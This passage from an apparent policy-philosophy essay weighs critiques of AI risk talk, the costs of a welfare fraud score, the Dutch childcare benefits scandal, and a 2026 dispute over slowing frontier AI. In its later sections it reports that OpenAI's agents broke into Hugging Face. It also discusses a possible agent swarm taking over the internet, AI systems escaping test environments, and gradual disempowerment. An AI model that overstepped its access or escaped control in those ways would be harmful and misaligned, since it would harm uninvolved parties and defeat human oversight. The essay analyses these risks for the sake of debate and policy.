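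The history fits the charge less well. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, well before ChatGPT created a mass market for AI, and MIRI's founders were worrying about superintelligence years before that. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev report that MIRI wants a worldwide "off switch" for superintelligence, which would close down much of the industry. Ball himself thinks the technology companies now seem to believe their own myth, and people who believe a warning are not simply using it as a marketing trick.

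A California bill, SB 1047, came close to a test of the claim that the AI industry wants rules about distant catastrophes in order to avoid rules about its present products. The bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft and the legislature passed in 2024, addressed catastrophic harm from advanced models. It would have required safety testing and made large developers legally liable. If the claim were right, the industry should have welcomed the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The companies were not united, however, since Musk supported the bill and Anthropic came to support it cautiously after amendments.

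Critics also disagree about who belongs to the supposed alliance. Bareis and colleagues write that Andreessen's political ties helped make the existential-risk agenda central to American policy. But Oldenburg and Papyshev show that Andreessen's own manifesto counts concern about existential risk among the enemies of progress. An investor who wants AI to go faster has good reason to dismiss the danger, so anyone who distrusts warnings because they benefit the industry should distrust reassurance for the same reason.

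A more modest version of the charge is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, regardless of who started it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines describing AI as a threat to humanity became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured opinions, however, and ministers' time and foundations' budgets may be more limited than the public's capacity for worry, so talk of extinction could still divert them from present harms.

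Even clear proof that a company profits from a warning would not make the warning false. A vaccine manufacturer gains from news of a flu epidemic, and people still catch flu. Suppose you give an AI catastrophe a 5% chance, and a company then announces that its technology is dangerous. If it would have said so with a probability of 0.9 whether or not the danger was real, the announcement tells you nothing and you should stay at 5%. If it would have said so with a probability of 0.9 if the danger was real and 0.3 if it was not, your credence should rise to

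(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 13.6%

A motive to exaggerate brings the two probabilities closer together, which is a reason to ignore the announcement but not to go below 5%. A lower estimate would be justified only if the company were more likely to give the warning when there was no danger than when there was.

### From diagnosis to reform

Knowing who holds power over a technology doesn't settle what to do about it. A critic who finds that a welfare office's fraud score serves the treasury could consistently want to abolish the score, publish it, let claimants help redesign it, or use the same data to find people who haven't claimed what they are owed.

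Most of these authors propose remedies. Beck wants the people most exposed to a danger to help write the rules about it. Feenberg would bring more groups into design, and Birhane would begin with the people a system harms most. Véliz wants decisions about sentencing, bail and opportunities to depend on evidence and criteria that people can contest. Mühlhoff calls for democratic governments to regulate the industry. Oldenburg and Papyshev suggest that regulators keep monitoring systems in use and reclassify them when they cause unexpected harm, whereas the EU's AI Act relies on categories set in advance. DAIR pays the community members who help with its research and counts a decision not to build something as a legitimate result.

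Several of these reforms are easy to try. A welfare office could put claimants on the committee that chooses what its software predicts, and give them the right to reject a design. It could also test the score on a random sample of cases and publish the errors. Claimants would then have some power over the definition of fraud, and could use the published errors to exercise it.

The same ideas are harder to apply to the most powerful AI systems, because these systems affect almost everyone and people's interests conflict. Patients waiting for a cure, workers who might lose their jobs and people who fear extinction can all claim to be among those with the most at stake. Spreading control of AI could also spread its dangers, so a government that wants to weaken the large companies still has to judge how likely great damage is.

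## Whether hard-to-quantify harms fit a probabilistic frame

A welfare office that publishes its software's errors, as critics of prediction would like, still has to decide how much those errors matter. It can easily count a month of missing payments. It will find it harder to put a figure on the humiliation of a false accusation, or on the damage when a whole town stops trusting the office. Harms like these can be difficult to include in an expected-value calculation for five reasons:

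- Nobody has measured the harm well.
- The harm shares no scale with the other values at stake.
- The harm is structural and has no moment of occurrence.
- The harm changes the preferences by which people would judge it.
- The harm is a wrong even if nobody ends up worse off.

Poor measurement and the lack of a specific moment when the harm occurs mainly make it hard to state a probability. The other three problems concern value, and better forecasts would not solve them.

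### A fraud score for 100,000 claimants

Suppose a welfare agency runs a fraud-detection program on 100,000 claimants, 2% of whom are committing fraud. The program flags 80% of the fraudsters and 5% of everyone else. It therefore flags 1,600 of the 2,000 fraudsters and 4,900 of the 98,000 other claimants, so about three-quarters of the people it flags are innocent.

Suppose also that the agency recovers €3,000 from each fraudster it catches and spends €200 on each investigation. An innocent person under investigation loses €150 through late payments and time spent finding documents.

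| | People | Value per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud recovered | 1,600 | +€3,000 | +€4,800,000 |
| Cost of investigations | 6,500 | −€200 | −€1,300,000 |
| Losses of innocent people | 4,900 | −€150 | −€735,000 |
| Net gain | | | +€2,765,000 |

Humiliation would add a further cost for each of the 4,900 innocent people. The program breaks even if that cost averages €2,765,000/4,900, or about €564 per person. The agency therefore needs only a good reason to think the average is above or below €564, not an exact figure.

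Lost trust would mostly harm people whom the program never flags. If 1% of the 93,100 innocent people it doesn't flag became too frightened to claim €2,000 a year, they would lose about €1.9 million a year in total. A survey might detect this. A general belief that the state treats poor people as suspects would be harder to quantify.

The table has no obvious row for an unexplained accusation. The agency owes an explanation to all 6,500 people it investigates, including the guilty, and it wrongs anyone who doesn't get one, even if it closes the case the next day. If Kaminski is right that risk law favours harms that regulators can count, an agency will tend to leave this kind of harm out.

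### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office wrongly labelled thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their childcare benefits and demanded back what it had already paid (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Families fell into debt, couples divorced and some parents lost custody of their children. The scandal became public in 2018. Two years later the Dutch data protection authority found that the office had unlawfully used applicants' nationality in its checks, and a parliamentary committee called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice.

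NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) traces the false accusations to an algorithm. But the official grounds for compensation, set out in Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), concern how the tax office handled cases. Parents qualify if the office treated them with bias, applied the law too harshly, or wrongly classified their conduct as deliberate or grossly negligent. The harm of a false alarm depended heavily on what the office did next, so even an accurate estimate of the error rate would have left out much of that harm.

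The government at first expected several thousand victims. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, with an average award of €40,418 (Palmen, 2026, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen*). It pays €500 in non-material damages for each half-year that the problems lasted, and material damages of 25% of the sum the parent wrongly lost. At those rates, a parent who lost €10,000 and had problems for eight years would get €8,000 + €2,500 = €10,500. But every victim gets at least €30,000, and for about 61% of them this minimum determined the award instead of the formula.

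If the imaginary agency used the Dutch rate for non-material harm, the result would depend on how long innocent people spent under suspicion. The program would still come out €315,000 ahead if they spent six months, but about €2.1 million behind if they spent a year. Rare disasters could matter even more. If only 69 of the 4,900 innocent people suffered harm worth the average Dutch award, the net gain would disappear.

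The Dutch government also had to decide whom to believe. It counted parents as victims if the tax office had stopped their benefits without first sending a letter, because they'd had no chance to reply. Officials assumed the office's records were incomplete, so they accepted parents' word that no letter had come. In June 2026, NL Times relayed a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 compensation recipients were not victims, and that records of the letters existed. At €30,000 each, those awards would have cost at least €600 million.

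The ministry says nobody can know the number without reassessing every file. Parents could qualify on several grounds, and assessors stopped looking once they had accepted a missing letter as one of them. After years of treating innocent parents as guilty, the state preferred to risk accepting some parents who did not qualify.

### Harms that nobody has measured well

A harm can seem unmeasurable because nobody has tried hard enough to measure it. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reports that an independent examination traced the psychological complaints of two parents and their children to the benefits scandal. Their lawyer says this is the first time such a link has been established in a civil case. The finding came eight years after the scandal broke, so an agency that waits for proof of psychological harm may do a great deal of harm before the proof arrives.

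Researchers who measure the ethics of AI systems rarely study the people those systems affect. In their review of 791 measures, Rismani and colleagues found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement of one part of a system to harm that users experienced. About 13% of the measures concerned representational harm (demeaning, stereotyping or leaving out a social group). The measures of harm to society covered only loss of information and damage to the environment, not cultural or political harm. But some researchers ask people directly, for example with questionnaires about whether a system made them feel less than fully human.

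Poor measurement justifies using a wide range of estimates, but not leaving a harm out. The agency could run its program on a few hundred claimants, interview those wrongly accused, and check whether €564 still looked like a plausible upper limit. Poor measurement is the least serious of the five obstacles to probabilistic risk reasoning because more evidence can reduce it.

### Ruth Chang on hard choices

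The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that values may be comparable even if they are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Chang's example is a choice between a career in law and one in philosophy when neither seems better. If the careers were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice. For many people it wouldn't, so the careers are not equal either.

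Chang argues that a career in law and one in philosophy can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. Chang calls this fourth relation being "on a par". A brilliant career in law is clearly better than a dismal one in philosophy. If we improve the philosophical career in small steps, it would be odd for one small step to make the two incomparable.

No single set of numbers can represent parity. If a job in law and the same job with a higher salary are both on a par with a job in philosophy, the number for philosophy would have to equal two different numbers. Chang's view therefore conflicts with the completeness axiom, which expected utility theory needs. The philosopher John Broome thinks many of these cases involve vagueness instead, so it is neither true nor false that one career is better. On either view, there may be no exact price for the agency to find.

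Probabilities are still useful despite this objection. If a new version of the program caught as many fraudsters but had a false alarm rate of 3%, it would flag 1,960 fewer innocent people. If it cost the same, it would be better no matter how much weight the agency gave to humiliation. Probabilities are less helpful for choosing between versions when one saves more money and the other treats people with more respect.

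Chang thinks that when options are on a par, we can commit ourselves to one and so give ourselves a reason to choose it. This account is attractive for choosing a career, because the person who commits also lives with the result, but less so for an agency that commits itself to saving money, because the result falls on its claimants.

### Harms without a date

Forecasters usually estimate how likely an event is to happen by a deadline, but some harms build up gradually and have no clear date. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. They argue that these institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the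 economy.

If AI did most of the work, companies and governments would need people less. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept humans in charge might lose business to companies that didn't, and those companies might use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. People could lose influence even while growing richer, which the paper calls relative disempowerment. In a more extreme version, AI systems would outcompete people for land and energy until people struggled to meet their basic needs.

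Suppose someone could measure human influence, and it fell by 3% a year. It would halve in about 23 years, but no single year would look like a catastrophe. Expected value calculations can in principle account for this, because an outcome can be a whole history rather than a single event. In practice, forecasters must choose a threshold, such as wages falling below 20% of national income by 2060. The probability then depends on the threshold, and a wage threshold would miss the harm if people could keep their wages while losing their political influence.

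Some researchers assign probabilities anyway. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview recorded in August 2025. Doom here means the destruction of much of what humanity values, and two people could disagree about whether a given future qualified. The survey question that Kauk later put to language models combined extinction with similarly severe disempowerment, so the surveyed researchers' median answer of 5% doesn't show how much of the risk they attributed to people surviving but losing power.

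Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios are less likely than they appear, because they include feedback that speeds up the decline but not the political movements and changes of attitude that could slow or reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but they expect pressure in one area to weaken resistance in another. They and Jedlička therefore disagree about how strong the resistance would be, which is a question of probability, although nobody has much evidence to answer it.

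It can also be hard to judge how bad a structural harm is. Someone who cares only about living standards would find little wrong with relative disempowerment, but someone who thinks people should govern themselves might consider it a disaster. Without a date, a forecast is harder to define and check, but still possible.

### Harms that change what people want

Suppose claimants at first regard a false accusation as a harm worth €600. With 4,900 false accusations, the program has a net loss of €175,000. After ten years of scoring, people have come to expect suspicion and value the harm at €100. The program now has a net benefit of about €2.3 million, although it treats people exactly as it did before.

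The philosopher Jon Elster called such changes adaptive preferences, and the economist Amartya Sen warned that people in lasting hardship may learn to want very little. Loss of moral skill could work the same way. A manager who no longer knows how to hold a difficult conversation might see no reason to learn. People who grew up with little influence over their government might not miss it.

A forecaster can estimate how preferences will change, but that doesn't settle which preferences should count. Using only those people held before the change would be a mistake. Disabled people, for example, often rate their lives more highly than outsiders expect, and it would be insulting to dismiss their judgement as mere adaptation. Asking people who have experienced both situations can help, but they may disagree, and a change that affects a whole society may leave nobody to ask. Calculating expected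 value requires a settled way to value outcomes, so not knowing which preferences to use is a more serious obstacle than poor measurement.

### Wrongs that leave nobody worse off

If an official reads an innocent claimant's private messages, finds nothing and never tells anyone, the claimant loses no money and suffers no distress, but most people would say the official has wronged them. Similarly, the Dutch tax office could wrong a parent by stopping a benefit without a hearing, even if the parent had no right to the benefit and would have lost it anyway.

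An expected-value calculation can include the wrong by assigning it a negative value. But the official is then permitted to read the messages whenever the expected gain outweighs the wrong, and may even have to read one person's messages to stop two colleagues from reading other people's. Probabilities are still useful for deciding which safeguards would prevent the most violations, but a constraint describes this kind of wrong better than a negative value does.

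### Attempts to put intangible harms on a scale

Economists often ask people what they would pay to avoid a harm, or infer it from what they already spend. This method, called willingness to pay, gives the agency a figure in euros based on people's own trade-offs. But a claimant with €20 to spare cannot offer much to avoid humiliation, so the method assigns a low value to poor people's dignity.

The value people put on a harm also depends on whether they are asked what they would pay to avoid it or what they would demand to accept it. In 2002, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies and found that people demanded, on average, about seven times as much to give something up as they would pay to get it. Suppose claimants would pay €100 to avoid a false accusation but would demand €700 to accept one. The program has a net benefit of about €2.3 million at the lower figure and a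 net loss of €665,000 at the higher one. To choose between the figures, the agency has to decide whether claimants should have to pay to avoid suspicion or the agency should have to pay for their agreement. That is a question about rights, which can't be settled by measuring willingness to pay.

Health economists use quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year of full health counts as 1 and a year of poorer health counts as less. Suppose false accusations leave 5% of the innocent people, or 245, depressed for six months, and a year with depression counts as 0.7. Together they lose 245 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 37 QALYs. At €50,000 per QALY, the loss is about €1.8 million. QALYs count rich and poor people's health equally, but someone who feels deeply insulted and stays healthy loses none. Critics also object that extending a disabled person's life can earn fewer QALYs than extending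 someone else's.

Ordinal scales rank harms without measuring how far apart they are. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, prefer these scales because exact severity scores are often arbitrary. They cite evidence that curators of an incident database rated the same incident differently. Their ranking of harm categories stayed stable when they changed the order of severity or added noise to the ratings.

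A ranking is less useful when one option causes more harms and another causes worse ones. Suppose one version of the fraud program causes 4,900 minor harms, while another causes 2,000 minor harms and 50 severe ones. Ranking severe harms above minor ones is consistent with counting a severe harm as 10 minor ones or as 100. If it counts as 10, the second version is better, with a total of 2,500. If it counts as 100, the second version's total is 7,000 and the first is better.

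Treating ranks as exact numbers can also produce absurdly precise results. Khan and Prithula (2026), in *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, rated how directly eleven ethical theories condemn various harms, turned the ratings into scores and calculated p-values. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if a starting assumption were true. For physical harm, theirs is about 2 in 100 billion. But their test appears to start by assuming that the average score is zero, meaning neutral, although they had rated no theory as neutral about any of the harms. The p-value therefore adds nothing to their judgement that ethical theories condemn injuring people.

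In multi-criteria analysis, officials score each option on several criteria and give each criterion a weight. Suppose the fraud program scores 90 for savings and 20 for dignity, while random checks score 40 and 80. With weights of 60% for savings and 40% for dignity, the program wins by 62 to 56. With equal weights, random checks win by 60 to 55. Everyone can see the weights and argue about them, which is an advantage over a hidden judgement. But the weights still set how much savings can make up for a loss of dignity, and a score of 80 for dignity is no easier to justify than a sum in euros.

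Human-rights evaluations measure different aspects of a harm separately. When Raman and colleagues tested models on the false claim about Haitian immigrants, Claude Sonnet 3.7 left it uncorrected in 13.8% of its headlines, compared with 24.8% for Llama 4 Maverick. But Claude's uncorrected headlines referred to ethnicity more often than any other model's (72.8%), a representational harm that a single error rate would not have shown.

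Turning the results into a judgement about rights still takes discretion. Raman and colleagues graded the likelihood of harm to readers' access to information as medium, when 18.5% of headlines left the claim uncorrected. They graded it as high for freedom of thought, although only 3% of headlines significantly strengthened a partisan slant and 0.2% reversed one. The models also often added references to identity. Raman and colleagues warn that such metrics can favour what is easy to measure, and they don't combine them into one score. An editor therefore has more information, but no rule for choosing between a model that makes fewer mistakes and one whose mistakes are less demeaning.

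### Whether a harm without a price counts for nothing

Defenders of these methods can reply that refusing to price a harm often gives it a weight of zero, and this is their best argument. If the agency leaves humiliation out of its table, the program still appears to produce a gain of €2.8 million, and no official has to defend the omission. Even a rough figure of €300 per person would more than halve that gain and give claimants a number to dispute.

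But a constraint can give weight to a harm without putting a price on it. Suppose the agency may not stop anyone's payments until it has explained its suspicion and heard a reply. If this costs €100 for each of the 6,500 people flagged, the program's net gain falls to about €2.1 million. At €500 each, the program loses €485,000. At that cost, an agency that valued each hearing at €300 would skip the hearings and keep the program, whereas an agency bound by the constraint would have to give up the program.

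Constraints cannot remove every trade-off. The agency can give up a fraud program, but it must keep paying benefits. If hearings delayed payments until families went hungry, it would have to weigh giving one claimant a hearing against paying another in time to buy food.

Deliberation can help people choose among several designs that satisfy the constraints. Claimants, taxpayers and officials can hear evidence about each design, give reasons and choose. An economist could later calculate the price implied by their choice, but they did not need that price to choose. If Chang is right that some designs are on a par, the people who will live under a design should take part in committing to it. Deliberation can fail if, for example, officials pick a compliant panel or a few confident speakers dominate. Participants need some power to reject a design, or the decision may again give dignity no weight.

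The Dutch government has used both prices and other remedies. It needed a figure for non-material harm because it owed victims money, but paying €500 for each half-year of harm does not entitle it to cause more. The ministry describes the fixed sums it pays for additional damage as recognition, not a precise calculation. Officials also apologise to victims on the government's behalf. Nieuws.nl's *Excuses aan uithuisgeplaatste kinderen toeslagen in januari* (2026) reports that the cabinet plans to apologise in January to children from affected families who were taken from their homes. The government would still owe them an apology if it increased their compensation instead.

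## What each approach says about slowing frontier AI

In September 2026, a researcher's resignation started a public dispute about whether the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable systems, are risking everyone's life and should slow down.

### From a resignation to three bills

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, though not fake. He said that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone. Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower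 gave up his equity to leave the company* that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that racing would force it to.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and added that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

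Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay that weekend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. Since about the summer, AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made progress drastically faster. And OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

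- companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's
- companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that he promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that legislators had no consensus and that President Trump opposed regulation. Everett and Gold's *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) judged that Congress had essentially no time to act before the November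 elections.

On 29 September Trump and six companies agreed instead on a one-page accord, which he called "morally binding". It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

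In November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and limit both AI self-improvement and the overall pace of progress. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using its most advanced models to improve future ones. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

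By early December Congress had three serious bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence for each release. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Londono (2026), who argues for light-touch rules in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any of these bills would have to survive a presidential veto.

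### Expected value: what a year's delay has to achieve

Someone who maximises expected value would weigh how much a slowdown reduces the chance of catastrophe against what people lose by waiting. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, so a delay could lead to many deaths. He also thinks an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

About 62 million people die each year. Suppose AI would prevent half of those deaths, and a slowdown postpones this by one year. During the delay, 31 million people die whom AI would have saved, or 0.37% of the 8.3 billion alive. If we count only people alive today and value every death equally, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. A year of research would have to remove about a twenty-seventh of the risk if we start from Hubinger's 10%,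 and nearly all of it if we start from the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Two maximisers can therefore reach opposite conclusions. They can also disagree about how much risk rivals would add. If the research cuts the risk by one point, but a less careful developer takes the lead and adds 0.7 points, the net reduction of 0.3 points isn't enough to justify slowing down. Counting future generations would make a much smaller reduction worthwhile.

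Hubinger's figure alone does not show how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. Suppose one person thinks a slowdown is as likely as not, and puts the risk of extinction at 4% with it and 16% without it, for an overall credence of 10%. A second person who gives a slowdown the same odds, but puts the two risks at 9.9% and 10.1%, also has a credence of 10% but should oppose the year's delay. News reports also disagreed on whether the figure was conditional. Hubinger attaches no condition to it in the post that Stanciuc quotes, but *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) describes it as the chance without proper safeguards, and adds that Hubinger considers current risks low.

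Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because people's choices change the risk. His objection applies to quoting a single p(doom), but not to expected value, which requires a probability for each option. He believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that good engineering and moderate caution are enough. Anthropic hopes that leading the field will let it raise other companies to its standards, but Mowshowitz considers those standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks its lead also encourages others to race.

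### Sceptics: what anyone has observed

Sceptics of extinction probabilities would ask which claims can be checked. Jake Gold's *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) shares Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that people forecasting extinction have no past cases or track record to rely on. Gold adds that people who hear "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate.

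The lack of past cases does not affect Amodei's second reason, because the attack on Hugging Face happened. His warning about the next 6 to 12 months is also easier to test than a p(doom), though he said only that a swarm "could be capable" of taking over the internet. If no swarm has done so by the end of September 2027, he can say that none tried. Researchers could test the claim by releasing agents into a sealed copy of a large network.

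A speed limit would meet only one of Kapoor and Narayanan's three marks of an extraordinary policy. It would act on harms that have not yet appeared, but it would burden the companies that might cause them, and Congress could adopt it by an ordinary vote. Mandatory incident reports would be much easier to justify. A sceptic might support nothing stricter than those reports and join Londono in asking for light rules. Another sceptic might agree with Tokson that a catastrophe nobody can quantify is a reason for precaution.

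### Deep uncertainty: what a 14-day wait does

People who choose under deep uncertainty would look for a plan that is tolerable whether or not the alarm is justified. They would need to know how each plan could fail and whether anyone could change course in time.

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period has some of the right features, because it slows self-improvement only slightly at first and more as development speeds up. Suppose developing each generation of models takes 90 days and needs the help of the previous generation. The wait lengthens the cycle to 104 days, so progress is about 13% slower. If AI later cuts development to 7 days, the wait triples the cycle to 21 days. However fast development becomes, there can be at most 26 generations a year. But the rule doesn't limit how much each generation improves, and it applies only to Anthropic.

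Supporters of maximin can disagree about whether to slow frontier AI because they can disagree about which outcome is worst. If it is extinction caused by developing AI too quickly, they should favour a pause that everyone observes. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If their doing so is the worst outcome, and a pause makes it possible, maximin may favour continuing development. The timing of the law is a problem in either case, because even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of it would not apply until the middle of 2028, well after the period Amodei is worried about.

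### Rights and consent: who agreed to this

Defenders of rights would ask who authorised the companies to expose everyone to this danger. To answer, they would look at how the benefits will be shared and whether the people exposed have any real control. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The poll is evidence against tacit consent to the present arrangement, but someone who wants guardrails may not want a pause. The poll also covered only Americans.

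Hubinger's statement matters here even if his 10% is badly wrong. Someone who points a gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger, believing there is a 1 in 10 chance it is loaded, acts wrongly even if it is empty. Amodei argues that Anthropic makes the total risk lower than it would be if the company did not exist. That would be a good answer from a maximiser, but many defenders of rights would reply that a person may not endanger strangers merely because others would otherwise endanger them more.

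They would probably recommend that a legislature set the limits and that injured people be able to sue. Amodei agrees with much of this. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he says that companies should pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, even if they have obeyed a safety law.

A defender of rights could still oppose a slowdown. A patient with a fatal disease might say that nobody asked for their consent to postpone a cure. Whether this complaint is as strong as a bystander's depends on whether people have a right to a treatment that doesn't exist yet, or only a right not to be endangered by others.

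### Philosophy of technology: imagining what could be lost

Mudd, in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, applies Anders's Promethean gap to the dispute. A *New York Times* editorial on Coxon's resignation had argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". Mudd replies that people first have to recognise the danger as real. Losing control of superintelligence is much harder to picture than a mushroom cloud, while AI enthusiasts describe cures, abundance and life on other planets in rich detail.

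A philosopher of this kind would want evidence about what moves people to act. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press, so an abstract danger can at least attract attention. That doesn't show whether people will accept slower medical progress because of the danger.

Jonas's rule supports a slowdown, because it forbids risking humanity's existence to get cures sooner. Amodei's point about authoritarian states would count against a slowdown only if an authoritarian lead in AI would be about as bad as extinction. Thomson's concerns give less support to a slowdown, because a student who lets a chatbot write an essay doesn't learn more if the next chatbot is delayed by two weeks.

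### Critical theory: who sets the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts Amodei's claim that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing it. In his first essay, Amodei says coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

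The design of a limit affects who gains from it. Suppose the leading company scores 100 on some measure of capability and its rival scores 80. If a law limits both to 10% growth a year, they can reach 110 and 88 after one year, and the gap widens. If the law instead caps scores at 105, the rival can catch up. A critical theorist would therefore ask which kind of limit each company supports, who drafted the limit, and who pays the people who check compliance.

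Critical theorists can agree on these questions and still disagree about a slowdown. One might support it because it puts a powerful industry under public control, and another might oppose it because it protects the largest companies. Both would object to leaving the matter to a voluntary agreement.

### Six reasons for the same evaluators

Outside evaluation appears in the White House accord, in Amodei's proposals and in all three bills. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. People can support the measure for quite different reasons:

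| Approach | What outside evaluators could supply |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Better estimates of how far each safeguard reduces the risk |
| Scepticism about the numbers | Observed failures in place of personal estimates |
| Deep uncertainty | Early signs of trouble, while there is time to change course |
| Rights and consent | Someone inside the company who answers to the people exposed |
| Philosophy of technology | A record of how staff come to depend on the systems they supervise |
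| Critical theory | Information that the company would otherwise control |

They would disagree about how much power evaluators should have. A sceptic might be content with published reports, whereas a defender of rights might want evaluators who can stop a release. A critical theorist would ask who can dismiss the testers, since the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent organisations, while the SAFE AI Act has the government do the testing.

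Evaluators might also make it easier for companies to slow down together. If each company would rather slow down if the others do, evaluators may only need to confirm that everyone is complying. If each would rather race while the others slow down, evaluators' reports will only expose the cheats, and governments will need to impose penalties. Karpf notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, but companies would have a reason to do that in either situation.

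Incident reporting has similarly broad appeal. Amodei's second essay welcomes a hotline that the White House arranged with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments can both want a warning when a system escapes, even if they disagree about p(doom) and much else.

### Whether the estimates carry information

In the example of a one-year delay, forecasters would only need to judge whether the delay cuts the risk by more or less than 0.37 points. The tournament results give little reason to think they can, since accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to people's views of long-term risk.

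A better test would ask experts to predict the effects of safety measures. Researchers could ask worried and unworried experts how far extra months of safety work on a model will reduce its attempts to escape from a test environment, then do the work and count the attempts. If one group repeatedly predicted better, its view of a slowdown would deserve more weight. If neither group beat a simple guess, Gold's objection would be stronger. A tested theory of when AI systems resist control would settle more than either result.

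### Whether outcomes are all that matters

Suppose two countries build the same AI system, with the same risk and benefits. In the first, voters approved the project after a long debate, while in the second, a company's board approved it secretly and nobody ever finds out. Anyone who thinks the second country's people have been wronged believes that something besides outcomes matters, unless they count the wrong itself as part of the outcome.

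No experiment can settle this. A consequentialist could argue that we dislike secret decisions because they usually turn out badly, and that this dislike misleads us in this artificial case. To win the argument, they would have to explain our other judgements about consent equally well. Defenders of rights would have to finish what Hansson began and say which risks people may impose without consent.

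### Who has to justify themselves

If neither side of the debate over slowing frontier AI can prove its case, the side with the burden of proof loses. Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on people who want to restrict others. Coxon's complaint implies that it belongs to the companies, and the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety.

Who bears the burden of proof depends partly on whether building frontier AI is a private activity. A company that endangers only its willing customers has a strong claim to be left alone. The break-in at Hugging Face counts against treating AI development as private, because the agents attacked a company that had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's evaluation. If developers could show that their tests and products reliably harm no outsiders, the burden would shift back towards regulators. The burden could also vary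 with the measure, since a government needs less evidence to send in an evaluator than to forbid a training run.

### Whether present and future harms compete

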